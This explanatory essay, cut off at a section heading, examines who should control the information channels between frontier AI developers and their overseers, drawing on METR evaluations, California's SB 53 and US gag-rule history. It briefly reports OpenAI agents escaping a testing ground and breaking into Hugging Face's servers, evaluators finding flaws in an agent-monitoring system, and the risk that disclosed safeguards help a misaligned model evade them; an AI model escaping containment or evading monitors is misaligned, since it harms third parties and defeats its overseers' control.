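# Who should control the information channels between AI developers and their overseers

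## What channels run between an AI developer and those who oversee it?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. Their overseers are the outsiders who help check them: regulators, legislators, evaluators from other organisations, and the public. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) observed that most of what overseers know about the technology and its risks comes from the developers themselves, at a time when the Trump administration has encouraged the companies to police themselves on safety.

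An information channel is any route by which knowledge leaves the developer, such as a published safety report or a researcher's phone call to a senator's office. A channel is official if management has authorised and staffed it, and direct if staff and overseers can use it without management's permission. Some organisations allow only a single official channel, which means that all contact with overseers must go through one office or have its permission.

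Should a developer control the only channels through which overseers learn what its staff know? If not, who else should be able to open a channel, and who should decide what passes through it and what the public can read?

### The people at each end

Inside a developer, research teams train the models. Safety teams test them for dangerous abilities and study how they behave. Security teams guard the company's secrets against outside thieves and leaks by staff. Lawyers work out what the company must report and what it may withhold, policy staff deal with governments, and a communications office handles the press. Committees sit above all of these. For example, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed published an open letter in October 2026 to board members, a Safety and Security Committee, a Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI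 defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

The people who know most about a model's behaviour work in research and safety, but it is usually the legal, policy and communications staff who have permission to speak for the company. Sometimes one person has both the knowledge and the permission. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, wrote that he had been OpenAI's main technical contact for an outside evaluator and that talking to it "was my job".

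Overseers differ in what they can do with what they learn. A regulator can restrict or punish the developer. A legislature can hold hearings and change the law. Governments also run testing bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which examine models in cooperation with developers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits both with improving the security of the company's systems.

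Private evaluators have no legal powers. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), the evaluator that appears most often in the events of 2026, is a nonprofit funded by donations, but it receives model access and usage credits from the companies it assesses. The public mostly learns what the company, an overseer or a journalist decides to pass on.

### Six routes out of the company

The most familiar channel is the developer's own publications and briefings, for which the developer chooses the subject, wording and timing. These include the technical reports that accompany new models, and frontier safety frameworks, in which a company describes how it plans to manage the risks of more capable systems. Twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

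Legally required reports leave developers less choice about what to disclose. California's SB 53, a 2025 frontier AI law, requires large developers to send the state a confidential quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and to report serious incidents by a deadline. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the law requires summaries but not the underlying test data. The state therefore has no independent means of checking a company's account of its own results.

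When a government authority demands information from a developer, the authority chooses the questions. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer protection, has opened an industry-wide probe of AI companies, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Outside evaluators need the developer's agreement. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess their most capable internal models. METR could read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

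The last two routes begin with individuals. A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids an employer to retaliate against the worker who made it. SB 53 gives this protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act has no such provision, though Kwon and Casper find its rules on internal use nearly identical to SB 53's. Companies have their own policies for handling these reports, but outsiders can seldom read them. When Anthropic published its policy, AIWI, which campaigns for better whistleblowing systems at AI companies, knew of only one other developer that had done so, OpenAI.

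Leaks to the press are a channel that needs no one's permission. In October 2026, two anonymous sources told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating for significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. The Indian Express carried the report as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Both companies disputed parts of this account, and readers can't question the sources, but no outlet had reported the details of the talks before.

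Management writes the developer's publications, legal reports and answers to government demands, and negotiates the terms of evaluations. Only protected disclosures and leaks can reach an overseer without going through management.

### Contact, content and publication

A developer can control a channel in three ways. It can decide who speaks to whom (contact), what those people can see or say (content), and what becomes public and when (publication). A developer can give up one of these powers and keep the others.

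OpenAI's dispute with Korbak and his two colleagues is partly about whether the rule at issue limited whom they could talk to or what they could pass on. Korbak said the company told him he had broken its trust by dealing with a third party "through unsanctioned channels", according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI said the three had violated its policies on sensitive information, and denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns.

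The agreement that Anthropic announced with METR in October 2026 loosens all three powers, but by very different amounts. Six METR employees became embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. They have company hardware, office space and entry to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on the risk that models pursue unintended aims. Anthropic has therefore largely given up the power over contact for these six people.

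Anthropic kept more of the power over content. METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic gave up its veto over publication but kept a contractual right to redact information before a report appears, within narrow categories it defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

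CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a pilot, run from 21 July to 11 August 2026, in which OpenAI set different terms. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. The researchers had deep access to internal code and documentation and could speak to some technical staff, but they were escorted on site and worked on OpenAI's devices. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary ten weeks after the pilot ended. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Readers of the summary had no assurance equivalent to the one in METR's spring report, which stated that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the text noted it.

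The opposite combination, in which the developer has little power over publication but nearly all of the power over content, is very common. When a developer releases a model, thousands of outsiders can test it and publish what they find, while the training data and internal test results stay inside the company.

### Information asymmetry

These powers matter because developers have critical information about their systems that outsiders lack, which Bengio and colleagues call an information asymmetry. A developer knows which data it trained a model on, what safety problems arose during development and how the model performed on internal evaluations, and it keeps much of this to itself. Over 100 experts contributed to the report, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. The report describes the asymmetry but makes no policy recommendations.

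Almost no independent researcher who doubts a developer's account of its training methods can check it by building a second model, because developing a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in data, computing power and staff. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this cost has multiplied by roughly 3.5 each year since 2020.

Companies have some good reasons to withhold details of their training data, including protecting intellectual property and making their models more secure. But this secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material, and it deprives evaluators of information relevant to safety. For example, experiments have shown that developers can keep a model from acquiring dangerous biological knowledge by filtering its training data, so an evaluator would want to know what the data contained. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026),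 Anthropic writes that some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, and that it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself.

The asymmetry contributes to what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma for governments. Officials who act early on thin evidence may impose ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for better evidence may leave society exposed. Better channels would ease the dilemma but not remove it, because developers themselves cannot always predict which behaviours will emerge in a new model and often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output.

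### Models that only the developer can see

The asymmetry is widest for models that a company uses internally and has not released. Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Such a model writes code or runs experiments for the company but has no outside users.

Overseers can learn about a released model without its developer's cooperation, because users complain about it, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors analyze it. They learn about an internal model only when the company chooses to disclose information. The internal model may also be riskier. Companies often use "helpful-only" models, built to comply with any request, for research, and an internal system may have permission to change the company's code or launch training runs, which no customer's chatbot has.

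Kwon and Casper describe the regulator's position as circular. To establish that a rule covers a system, a regulator needs to know how much computing power went into training it, what it can do and how the company uses it. But the regulator often lacks the authority to demand those facts until it has established that the rule applies. Their clearest example is a US federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would let the Department of Energy obtain code, training data and the model itself on request, but the department would first have to know which company to ask. Registration, which the RAISE Act requires, solves only part of the problem, because it gives the state a list of developers but not of the systems they run internally. Kwon and Casper conclude that under the federal bill a company could run a highly capable internal system for years undetected, unless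 a whistleblower came forward or the company eventually released the model.

Accidents are an exception. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing ground and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development. The public learned of an internal system this way, but only after it had caused damage. Kwon and Casper had already made the same point about incident reports, which tell a regulator about the failure but not about the ordinary operations that preceded it.

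In November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation that Anthropic had invited, which made it clearer how much an outsider can miss. Three unreleased models had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR could identify them only as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, in place of the codenames that Anthropic's staff use. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

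The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone who looked only at the public models could still have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. Data from the internal models ruled this out. People inside and outside the company could therefore reasonably disagree even about how fast the technology was moving, because they had different data. Anthropic also controlled the information that corrected the outside view. It supplied the data, the scores came from its own version of a public index, and it redacted some of the findings that had most informed METR's conclusions about risk.

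Neither SB 53 nor the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies which facts about internally deployed models a developer should disclose, according to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*. This leaves much of the choice to the company. They propose that developers disclose what the models can do, what the company uses them for, which safeguards it applies and who has access. The public would get high-level summaries, while regulators and trusted third parties would get the sensitive details in confidence. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure carries risks even with these limits. News that a company has shifted computing power to internal research could push its rivals to do the same, and a description of its safeguards could help a misaligned model evade them.

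## Why would a developer want one official channel?

A single official channel lets a developer control both what its overseers are told and who may talk to them. Most arguments for such a channel are good reasons to control what is said but much weaker reasons to control who can speak, because a company can forbid everyone to reveal its trade secrets and still let any engineer call a regulator about a safety problem.

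### Secrets that rivals and foreign states want

Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numerical values that determine how it behaves, gets the model without paying to train it. Training methods are also valuable, and an engineer can explain some of them in one conversation. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee, Linwei Ding, of stealing confidential information about the company's AI technology. According to the US Department of Justice, Ding had told a talent programme that his own company's product would help China match international standards in computing infrastructure.

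On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder hidden behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. On 9 October, FBI agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications, and he has pleaded not guilty. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports prosecutors' claim that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly urged him to join an AI initiative in the kingdom.

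The case looked more like espionage in October than it did a month later. Attorney General Todd Blanche called it an alleged attempt "to steal sensitive communications", according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reports that prosecutors wrote that Alfozan might have wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government, or both. By late November, they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. A judge then ordered his release on a $1 million bond. But a prosecutor told the court that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens from OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer, according to The Times of Israel's *US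 judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

Even if prosecutors prove everything they allege, the case does little to support limiting who may talk to overseers. Alfozan had no authority to attend meetings in that room, and none of the allegations involves contact with a regulator or evaluator. OpenAI used its AI models and security footage to trace the device to him. Prosecutors say that OpenAI executives met government officials in the room around the time of the recording, so the room was also part of the official channel. Sending all of a developer's government contact through a few executives makes their meetings more valuable to a spy.

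Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI employees had raised security concerns with top leaders and the board, some of them before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. The report, carried by The Indian Express, describes a shared code repository in which anyone with access could read the details of projects unrelated to their own work. Researchers often modified the sandboxes where they test new models, and the changes weren't always checked for security problems. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at the company, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", which he shared with some board members after an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4. Some employees concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

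Elana Widmann, an OpenAI spokesperson, said protecting the company's technology, data and people was "a responsibility we take seriously and a matter of national importance". She defended its recent actions as the security programme "doing its job".

This is a good reason for strict control over content. OpenAI needs to limit who can open its repositories, and it can reasonably punish anyone who hands code or weights to an outsider, including an overseer with no secure place to keep them. But the weaknesses staff described were inside the company, and a ban on unapproved contact would have kept their warnings from a regulator who wanted to know whether OpenAI could protect its models. The public heard the warnings only because people spoke anonymously to journalists. After Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI announced its "next internal security sprint". The enquiry may not have prompted the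 announcement, since an executive had already moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August.

Competitors can also learn a company's secrets by hiring its staff, which is easier than waiting for a regulator to leak them. xAI sued OpenAI for allegedly poaching employees and encouraging them to steal source code, and in June 2026 a federal judge dismissed the suit for the second time. She held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

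Secrecy gives a developer one good reason to care about staff contact with overseers, because people reveal things in conversation without meaning to. METR's confidentiality policy lists some easy mistakes. An employee who confirms that METR has no access to a certain model has revealed something by exclusion, and a calendar entry can reveal a secret to anyone who walks past a meeting-room display. An engineer with no training could easily make similar mistakes on the phone with a senator's office.

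METR protects sensitive information by training its staff and limiting what they know. New staff practise answering sensitive questions in mock interviews. Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its outputs, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when both speakers know which model they mean. A developer could train its own staff in the same way and give them a list of overseers equipped to receive secrets. Each new recipient would still give hackers another target, and the evidence for METR's security comes mostly from METR itself, though it also holds an outside certification. These are reasons to choose recipients carefully, but they don't require the developer to approve each conversation.

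### Findings that help others build dangerous systems

Some safety research contains instructions for causing harm. An evaluator who shows that a model can help make a biological weapon may have to record which steps it helped with, and an attacker could use a report on the gaps in a monitoring system to avoid detection. Research on how a model acquired an ability could also help a less careful company reproduce it. Anthropic has defended its power to redact METR's reports partly on these grounds.

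The risk of spreading dangerous methods is probably the best argument for controlling publication, because nobody can recall a method once it is on the internet. The developer's researchers are also often the first to understand why a result is dangerous. But the argument is weak when the recipient is a regulator who can keep a secret, since a regulator most needs to know about the most dangerous findings.

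A list of protected categories, agreed before anyone knows the results, would meet most of the need. It could cover, for example, working attack methods, biological protocols and unpublished training techniques. Evaluators could then publish that a model has a dangerous ability and confidentially send the evidence to a government body.

However, a developer cannot always share a conclusion without revealing something about the method. If a company announces that a new approach to training has worked, its rivals know what to investigate, even without the details. METR, an evaluator that wants more openness from developers, treats broad judgements as sensitive for a similar reason. Its staff may say that one company's model outperformed another's on a set of tasks, but METR asks them to leave claims such as "no company is close to this level of ability" to official communication.

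A developer could use this argument to withhold almost anything, because nearly every informative result about a frontier model would be of some use to a competitor. Those same results may also embarrass the developer. If the developer alone decides which findings are too dangerous to share, an overseer can't tell whether it is withholding them out of caution or to protect itself. Someone outside the company needs to see at least a sample of what it withholds.

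### Partial views and early results

A researcher who sees a model fail a safety test on Monday may learn on Wednesday that the test was broken. If she has already called a regulator, officials may spend weeks on a false alarm, and the company may have to defend itself against a result its own staff no longer believe. She may also not know about a safeguard another team has built. With one official channel, managers can gather the evidence from every team and check it before anyone outside acts on it.

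In the dispute over OpenAI's code repository, for example, staff told Reuters that it exposed too much to too many people. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work was in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one did not contain the model weights. Both accounts may be true. Without OpenAI's reply, readers might have thought that any engineer could take the model weights, but they might not have learned from OpenAI alone that staff had complained for years.

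Official documents can also mislead when they are incomplete. Anthropic's first public prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, had blanks where investors expected third-quarter revenue. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) considered whether the quarter might be weaker than the very strong one before it, but found it more plausible that the accounts were unfinished. The company settled the question a week later by filling in the results. Anthropic now gives third-quarter revenue as $17.0 billion, more than twelve times the figure a year earlier.

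Early statements through official channels can be mistaken too. In the recording-device case, the attorney general spoke of theft within days of the arrest, and prosecutors later said they had no evidence that Alfozan had stolen trade secrets.

The need for accuracy therefore supports restricting who may speak for the company, a narrower rule than restricting who may speak to overseers at all. An engineer can tell an overseer what she saw, how she saw it and how sure she is, without claiming to give the company's position. The overseer can then ask the company to respond before acting or publishing. Hearing both accounts takes longer than accepting one, but it also protects the overseer from mistakes by the official channel.

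### Privilege, privacy and securities law

Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications in which it seeks legal advice from its lawyers. The privilege belongs to the company, which can lose it by sharing the advice with outsiders. Most US federal appeals courts that have considered the question hold that a company that gives privileged material to one government agency can no longer withhold it from others. A developer therefore has a reason to decide centrally who receives its legal advice.

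But privilege covers the communication with the lawyer and not the underlying facts, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Suppose an engineer tells the company's lawyer that a model has escaped from its test environment. The company can keep that conversation private, but privilege does not stop the engineer from telling a regulator about the escape. Privilege also does not cover communications in which a client seeks a lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud.

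Customer privacy gives a developer a similar reason. People give chatbots medical details and business secrets, and the company has duties to them under privacy law and its own contracts. Those duties limit which records any employee may pass on. But a company can protect customer data and privileged material without approving each conversation between employees and overseers, as Anthropic's agreement with METR shows.

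Securities law seems at first to give a better reason for controlling contact. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Regulation FD ("fair disclosure") in 2000 to stop companies from tipping off favoured investors. A listed company that gives important non-public information to market professionals, or to shareholders likely to trade on it, must also make that information public. It must do so at the same time if the disclosure was intentional, and promptly if it was not.

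Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Regulation FD now applies to Anthropic, as it already did to Google's parent company and Meta. It doesn't yet apply to OpenAI, which is reportedly considering a listing in 2027. At a listed developer, a private remark about an unreleased model's abilities could move the share price, so its lawyers will want to know who is talking to investors.

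However, Regulation FD mostly does not cover disclosures to overseers. It covers disclosures to the market, which does not normally include safety regulators, legislators or nonprofit evaluators. It also applies only to people who act on the company's behalf, chiefly senior officials and staff who regularly deal with investors, and it exempts disclosures to recipients who expressly agree to keep the information confidential. Insider-trading law is still a concern, because an evaluator who learns of an important result early could profit from it. METR's policy warns staff against betting on prediction markets about subjects they may have inside knowledge of.

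The rules on public offerings are stricter but temporary. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company generally may not offer its shares before it files a registration statement, and it must then make its written offers through a prospectus. The SEC interprets "offer" broadly enough to include publicity that stirs up interest in the shares. In 2004 Google added a *Playboy* interview with its founders to its offering documents because the interview could count as an offer. When Anthropic (2026) announced its own filing, it gave little more than the type of share, the exchange, the ticker symbol and where to get a prospectus, and added that the announcement "does not constitute an offer to sell".

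A company in this position has good reason to decide who gives interviews. But the rules still let it publish the factual information it regularly gives customers, and an engineer can answer a regulator's question about a safety test without offering shares for sale. Anthropic also dealt with the SEC in private throughout the process, submitting a confidential draft on 1 June 2026 and amending it five times before the public saw a version in October. During such a review, SEC staff can ask a company to support its claims or say more about its risks. Securities law therefore already provides the kind of confidential recipient that AI safety information needs.

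### Someone who can answer for the company

Overseers may want an official channel as much as the developer does. An engineer can describe a fault but usually can't promise that the company will fix it, hand over its records or delay a release. A regulator needs someone who can make those commitments and will face consequences if the company breaks them.

Under securities law, if a company's registration statement contains an important falsehood, investors can sue the company, its directors, and the executives who signed. The company cannot sell its shares until the registration takes effect, so it has a strong reason to answer the SEC's questions. California's SB 53 creates a much weaker incentive. It forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, or about eight minutes of revenue at Anthropic's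 third-quarter rate.

This argument supports requiring the developer to name a responsible person, but not banning everyone else from speaking. A regulator can punish a false statement only if it learns that the statement was false, which is unlikely if all its information comes from the office that made the statement.

A single office can also make false statements harder to punish. The executive who signs a report may not know what the researchers know, and SB 53 excuses statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. If researchers cannot speak to the regulator, the company can more easily present a misleading report as an honest mistake. A regulator that wants one accountable counterpart therefore also needs access to the people who did the work, so that it can question them.

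## What happened when governments made officials speak through one office?

Since 1902, US presidents and agency heads have tried several times to send everything their staff tell Congress through one office. Like a developer, they wanted accurate answers, a consistent message and someone in charge of both. Congress has generally let them keep the office but has passed laws against making it the only route.

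### The gag rules of 1902 and 1909

President Theodore Roosevelt's *Executive Order* (1902) forbade federal employees, on penalty of dismissal, to ask Congress for higher pay or to influence legislation in their own interest, except through the heads of their departments. His successor William Howard Taft's *Executive Order 1142* (November 1909) extended the rule to requests for legislation, money or congressional action of any kind. It also forbade bureau chiefs, their subordinates and military officers stationed in Washington to answer questions from Congress, except through their department head or with the department head's permission.

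Roosevelt's order limited lobbying, and Taft's also restricted the facts officials could give. The people who used a piece of government equipment could no longer tell a committee how old it was unless the department head agreed.

The orders stopped railway mail clerks, whose working conditions several congressmen described as dangerous, from telling Congress what they knew about the mail cars. Samuel Gompers, president of the American Federation of Labor, remarked that the orders might as well have forbidden members of Congress to ask. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Gags and Grievance*, a witness named Walter accused the Postmaster General of "misinforming the committee" about the cars' age and safety.

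*Department of Health and Human Services--Chief Actuary's Communications with Congress* (2004) summarizes the debate that followed. It is a legal opinion from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. Some members of Congress wanted to protect employees' right to petition their representatives. Others worried that the orders would limit what Congress could learn. Senator James Reed complained that the orders told employees to withhold information about public business even when a committee demanded it. Defenders of the orders predicted that discipline would collapse if clerks could go over their superiors' heads.

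The Lloyd-La Follette Act became law on 24 August 1912 as part of a postal funding bill. It bars anyone from denying or interfering with civil servants' right to petition Congress or to give information to either House, a committee or a member. Congress re-enacted the rule in nearly the same words in 1978, and it is now section 7211 of title 5 of the US Code. Its main weakness is that the courts that have considered the question have found it gives employees no right to sue.

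In 1971 the Postal Service tried to restore the single channel. Postmaster General Winton Blount made its Congressional Liaison Office the "sole voice" of the service and told employees to stop contacting congressional officers about postal business, though they could still petition their representatives as private citizens. Blount told a House committee that if Congress and the public held him responsible for the service, "I have to have control of it." He could not control answers sent from some 30,000 post offices. Senator Joseph Montoya replied that in any other department he could call "the man at the wheel" and get an answer, whereas postal staff now had to refer him to Washington.

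Blount's argument was a reasonable one for choosing who would state the Postal Service's position, but a poor one for stopping a local postmaster from telling a senator why the mail was late. Congress left the liaison office in place but barred the use of federal money to pay the salary of any postal official who prevented an employee from communicating with Congress. Since the 1998 fiscal year, the ban has applied to the whole government. It also covers officials who attempt or threaten to prevent such communication, and it applies whether the employee or the member of Congress starts the conversation.

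### The Medicare estimates

In 2003 Congress was debating whether to add prescription drugs to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older and disabled Americans. Members wanted to know what this would cost. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which works for Congress, produced one set of estimates, and Richard Foster, the chief actuary at the agency that runs Medicare, produced another. Foster was a career civil servant whose office had advised congressional committees for decades. When Congress wrote his post into law in 1997, it required him to follow professional standards of independence and allowed his removal only for cause.

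Foster's boss, Thomas Scully, was a political appointee. In June 2003, Scully's assistant told Foster not to answer requests from the House Ways and Means Committee and warned him of "extremely severe" consequences for insubordination. Scully told a congressional staffer that he would fire Foster "so fast his head would spin" if Foster gave Congress the wrong figures. From then on, Foster had to give his answers to Scully, who decided whether to pass them on.

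People often confuse the figures in this dispute, because they cover different versions of the law.

| Estimate | Date | What it covered | Cost, 2004 to 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foster's office | 11 June 2003 | Drug benefit in a Senate draft | $551.5 billion |
| CBO | November 2003 | Whole act | $395 billion |
| Foster's office | 23 December 2003 | Whole act | $534 billion |

Foster's office finished the $534 billion figure two weeks after the president signed the act, so Scully could not have hidden it from Congress before the vote. But by early June Foster already expected the drug benefit alone to cost far more than the $400 billion Congress had set as its target for the whole package. He shared those estimates with Scully, the White House and the president's budget office. Democratic staff on the Ways and Means Committee asked for an overall estimate in mid-June but did not get one.

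Foster told a U.S. House committee in March 2004 that he would have been less concerned if Scully had promptly forwarded every answer. But Scully forwarded only some of them, and Foster thought the reasons were political. GAO's account of the requests supports him. Three senators asked for similar estimates of the premiums patients would pay. Scully told Foster to brief the staff of Max Baucus, who was helping to write the Senate bill, but never approved replies to Edward Kennedy or Mark Dayton.

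The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (2004), the agency Scully had run, replied that Congress treats CBO's estimates as definitive, that newspapers had reported the disagreement during the debate, and that the department had warned the negotiators to expect a higher figure. These are fair points, and they make it hard to know whether Foster's numbers would have changed the vote. He might also have been wrong. Holtz-Eakin (2004), CBO's director, traced most of the $139 billion gap to different assumptions about how many people would enrol and what each would cost. Foster expected about 75 per cent of people eligible for the low-income subsidy to take it up, while CBO expected about two-thirds. Together with a higher cost per person, this added $47 billion to the gap. A year later Holtz-Eakin (2005) reported that CBO's projection for the drug benefit had hardly changed.

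Scully objected only to Congress seeing Foster's results. GAO found no indication that he had objected to Foster's methods or doubted the results. If legislators had seen them before the vote, they could have asked both offices to defend their assumptions about enrolment. They did so at a hearing in March 2004, but by then the bill was law.

Foster considered disobeying, but a senior lawyer he consulted at his own agency convinced him that Scully had the legal right to control his answers. He then decided to resign in protest, until his staff persuaded him that this would endanger the office. Administrations of both parties had evidently tried to control his estimates. The committee's Republican chairman, Bill Thomas, recalled defending him against similar pressure from the Clinton administration in 1997.

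### Can the executive control what its staff tell Congress?

Scully's order led to contradictory legal opinions in 2004. In April, Jack Maskell's *Agency Prohibiting a Federal Officer from Providing Accurate Cost Information* (2004), written for the Congressional Research Service, concluded that senior officials had no right to stop employees from giving Congress information on public policy. The Department of Justice's *Authority of Agency Officials to Prohibit Employees From Providing Information to Congress* (2004) reached the opposite conclusion in May.

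The narrower of the Justice Department's two arguments concerned executive privilege, which lets the president and his officials keep some communications confidential, including policy discussions that precede a decision. The department argued that Congress cannot override this privilege by giving junior employees a right to disclose protected material. It added that cost estimates made for internal use should generally count as privileged, though it had not examined the documents in dispute.

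The broader argument would apply even to information that isn't privileged. The Constitution gives executive power to the president and makes him responsible for carrying out the laws. He can only do this through subordinates, so he must be able to rely on their service. A law that lets them report to Congress without their superiors' approval weakens his control over the branch he has to run. On this view, the Lloyd-La Follette Act and the salary ban cannot constitutionally protect an official who discloses an estimate after a superior has told him to withhold it.

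The health department's inspector general partly agreed with each side. *Statement of Dara Corrigan Acting Principal Deputy Inspector General* confirmed that the agency had withheld estimates and that Scully had threatened Foster. Corrigan found no crime, but said she would have referred Scully for possible administrative action if he had still worked there. She also concluded that Foster had no legal authority to disclose information independently and that Scully had the final say over what went to Congress.

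In September, GAO nevertheless found that the salary ban covered Scully's conduct. It agreed that the executive may choose who presents its official positions and legislative proposals, and that forcing disclosure of classified material could raise constitutional problems. But members had asked Foster for estimates and technical help, not for the administration's opinion. The administration had published its own Medicare plan in March 2003, so later estimates of Congress's proposals were not part of its private deliberations about that plan. GAO also argued that the Justice Department had considered the president's interest in managing his staff without weighing it against Congress's need for information to make laws.

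GAO is part of the legislative branch and the Justice Department is part of the executive, and each unsurprisingly found in favour of its own branch. When GAO wrote, no court had held the salary ban or its predecessors unconstitutional. Both sides have since maintained their positions. GAO (2016) found that housing department officials had broken the same ban. The Department of Justice's *Attempted Exclusion of Agency Counsel from Congressional Depositions of Agency Employees* (2019) contends that Congress cannot make agency employees testify about matters that may involve privileged information without a government lawyer present.

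GAO's distinction between facts and official positions seems the better answer for a case like Foster's. An agency cannot run a coherent legislative programme if every employee negotiates on its behalf, but an actuary who explains his calculations is not negotiating. GAO recommended that the department recover Scully's pay from the first prohibition until his departure, but only after he had left and Congress had passed the bill.

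### The Pentagon's memorandum of October 2025

The Department of War (2025), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, introduced a much broader restriction on 15 October 2025. Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, required staff to get approval from the department's legislative affairs office before any interaction with Congress or state elected officials in their official capacity. The rule applied to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and to the commanders who run military operations. It covered formal reports, informal views, replies to questions, technical help with drafting laws, and conversations outside Washington.

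Hegseth and Feinberg wrote that unauthorised contact, "no matter how well-intentioned", might undermine the department's priorities and legislative goals. According to Axios' *Hegseth* (2025), a spokesman instead emphasised that the department wanted to be more accurate and responsive. He said the review it had begun concerned internal processes and would not change "how or from whom Congress receives information". That is hard to reconcile with the order, because requiring a general to get permission before answering a senator's aide changes how Congress receives information.

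The memorandum exempts the department's inspector general, who investigates waste and misconduct. The budget office remains the main contact for the committees that decide the department's funding, but must coordinate with legislative affairs. The general counsel also keeps his existing role. Most importantly, the memorandum does not limit employees' rights or duties under laws on communicating with Congress or protecting whistleblowers.

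This last exception probably makes the order easier to defend in court, but it gives little practical guidance. The Postal Service's 1971 directive contained a similar promise, and a newspaper pointed out at the time that employees could hardly stop all contact with Congress and also exercise their right to contact it. An officer who gets a call from a congressional office now has to decide whether she would be answering in her official capacity, which requires approval, or using a statutory right, which does not. The salary ban protects communication about any matter that concerns the employee's department, whether or not she speaks in her official capacity. Under GAO's 2004 opinion, an agency could require staff to report their contacts with Congress and ask them to include a liaison officer. But an office that can refuse permission can keep information from Congress, as Scully did.

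The volume of contacts is another problem. A former senior official told CNN that the department has thousands of engagements a month with Congress and state officials, on subjects from personnel to military bases, and that approving each one in advance would be difficult. Senator Montoya had complained of delay when the Postal Service centralised a much simpler set of enquiries.

Two days after the order, Dane Hughes, the official in charge of legislative affairs, announced a working group to review how the department dealt with Congress. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that offices had 30 days to hand over organisation charts, the names of staff who supported work with Congress and details of the tools they used to track contacts. Hughes had 90 days to recommend changes. The department was also tightening control over the press. On the day of the order, most Pentagon reporters left the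 building rather than accept new rules, according to an Associated Press report in The Washington Times (2025).

### Scientists and the press office

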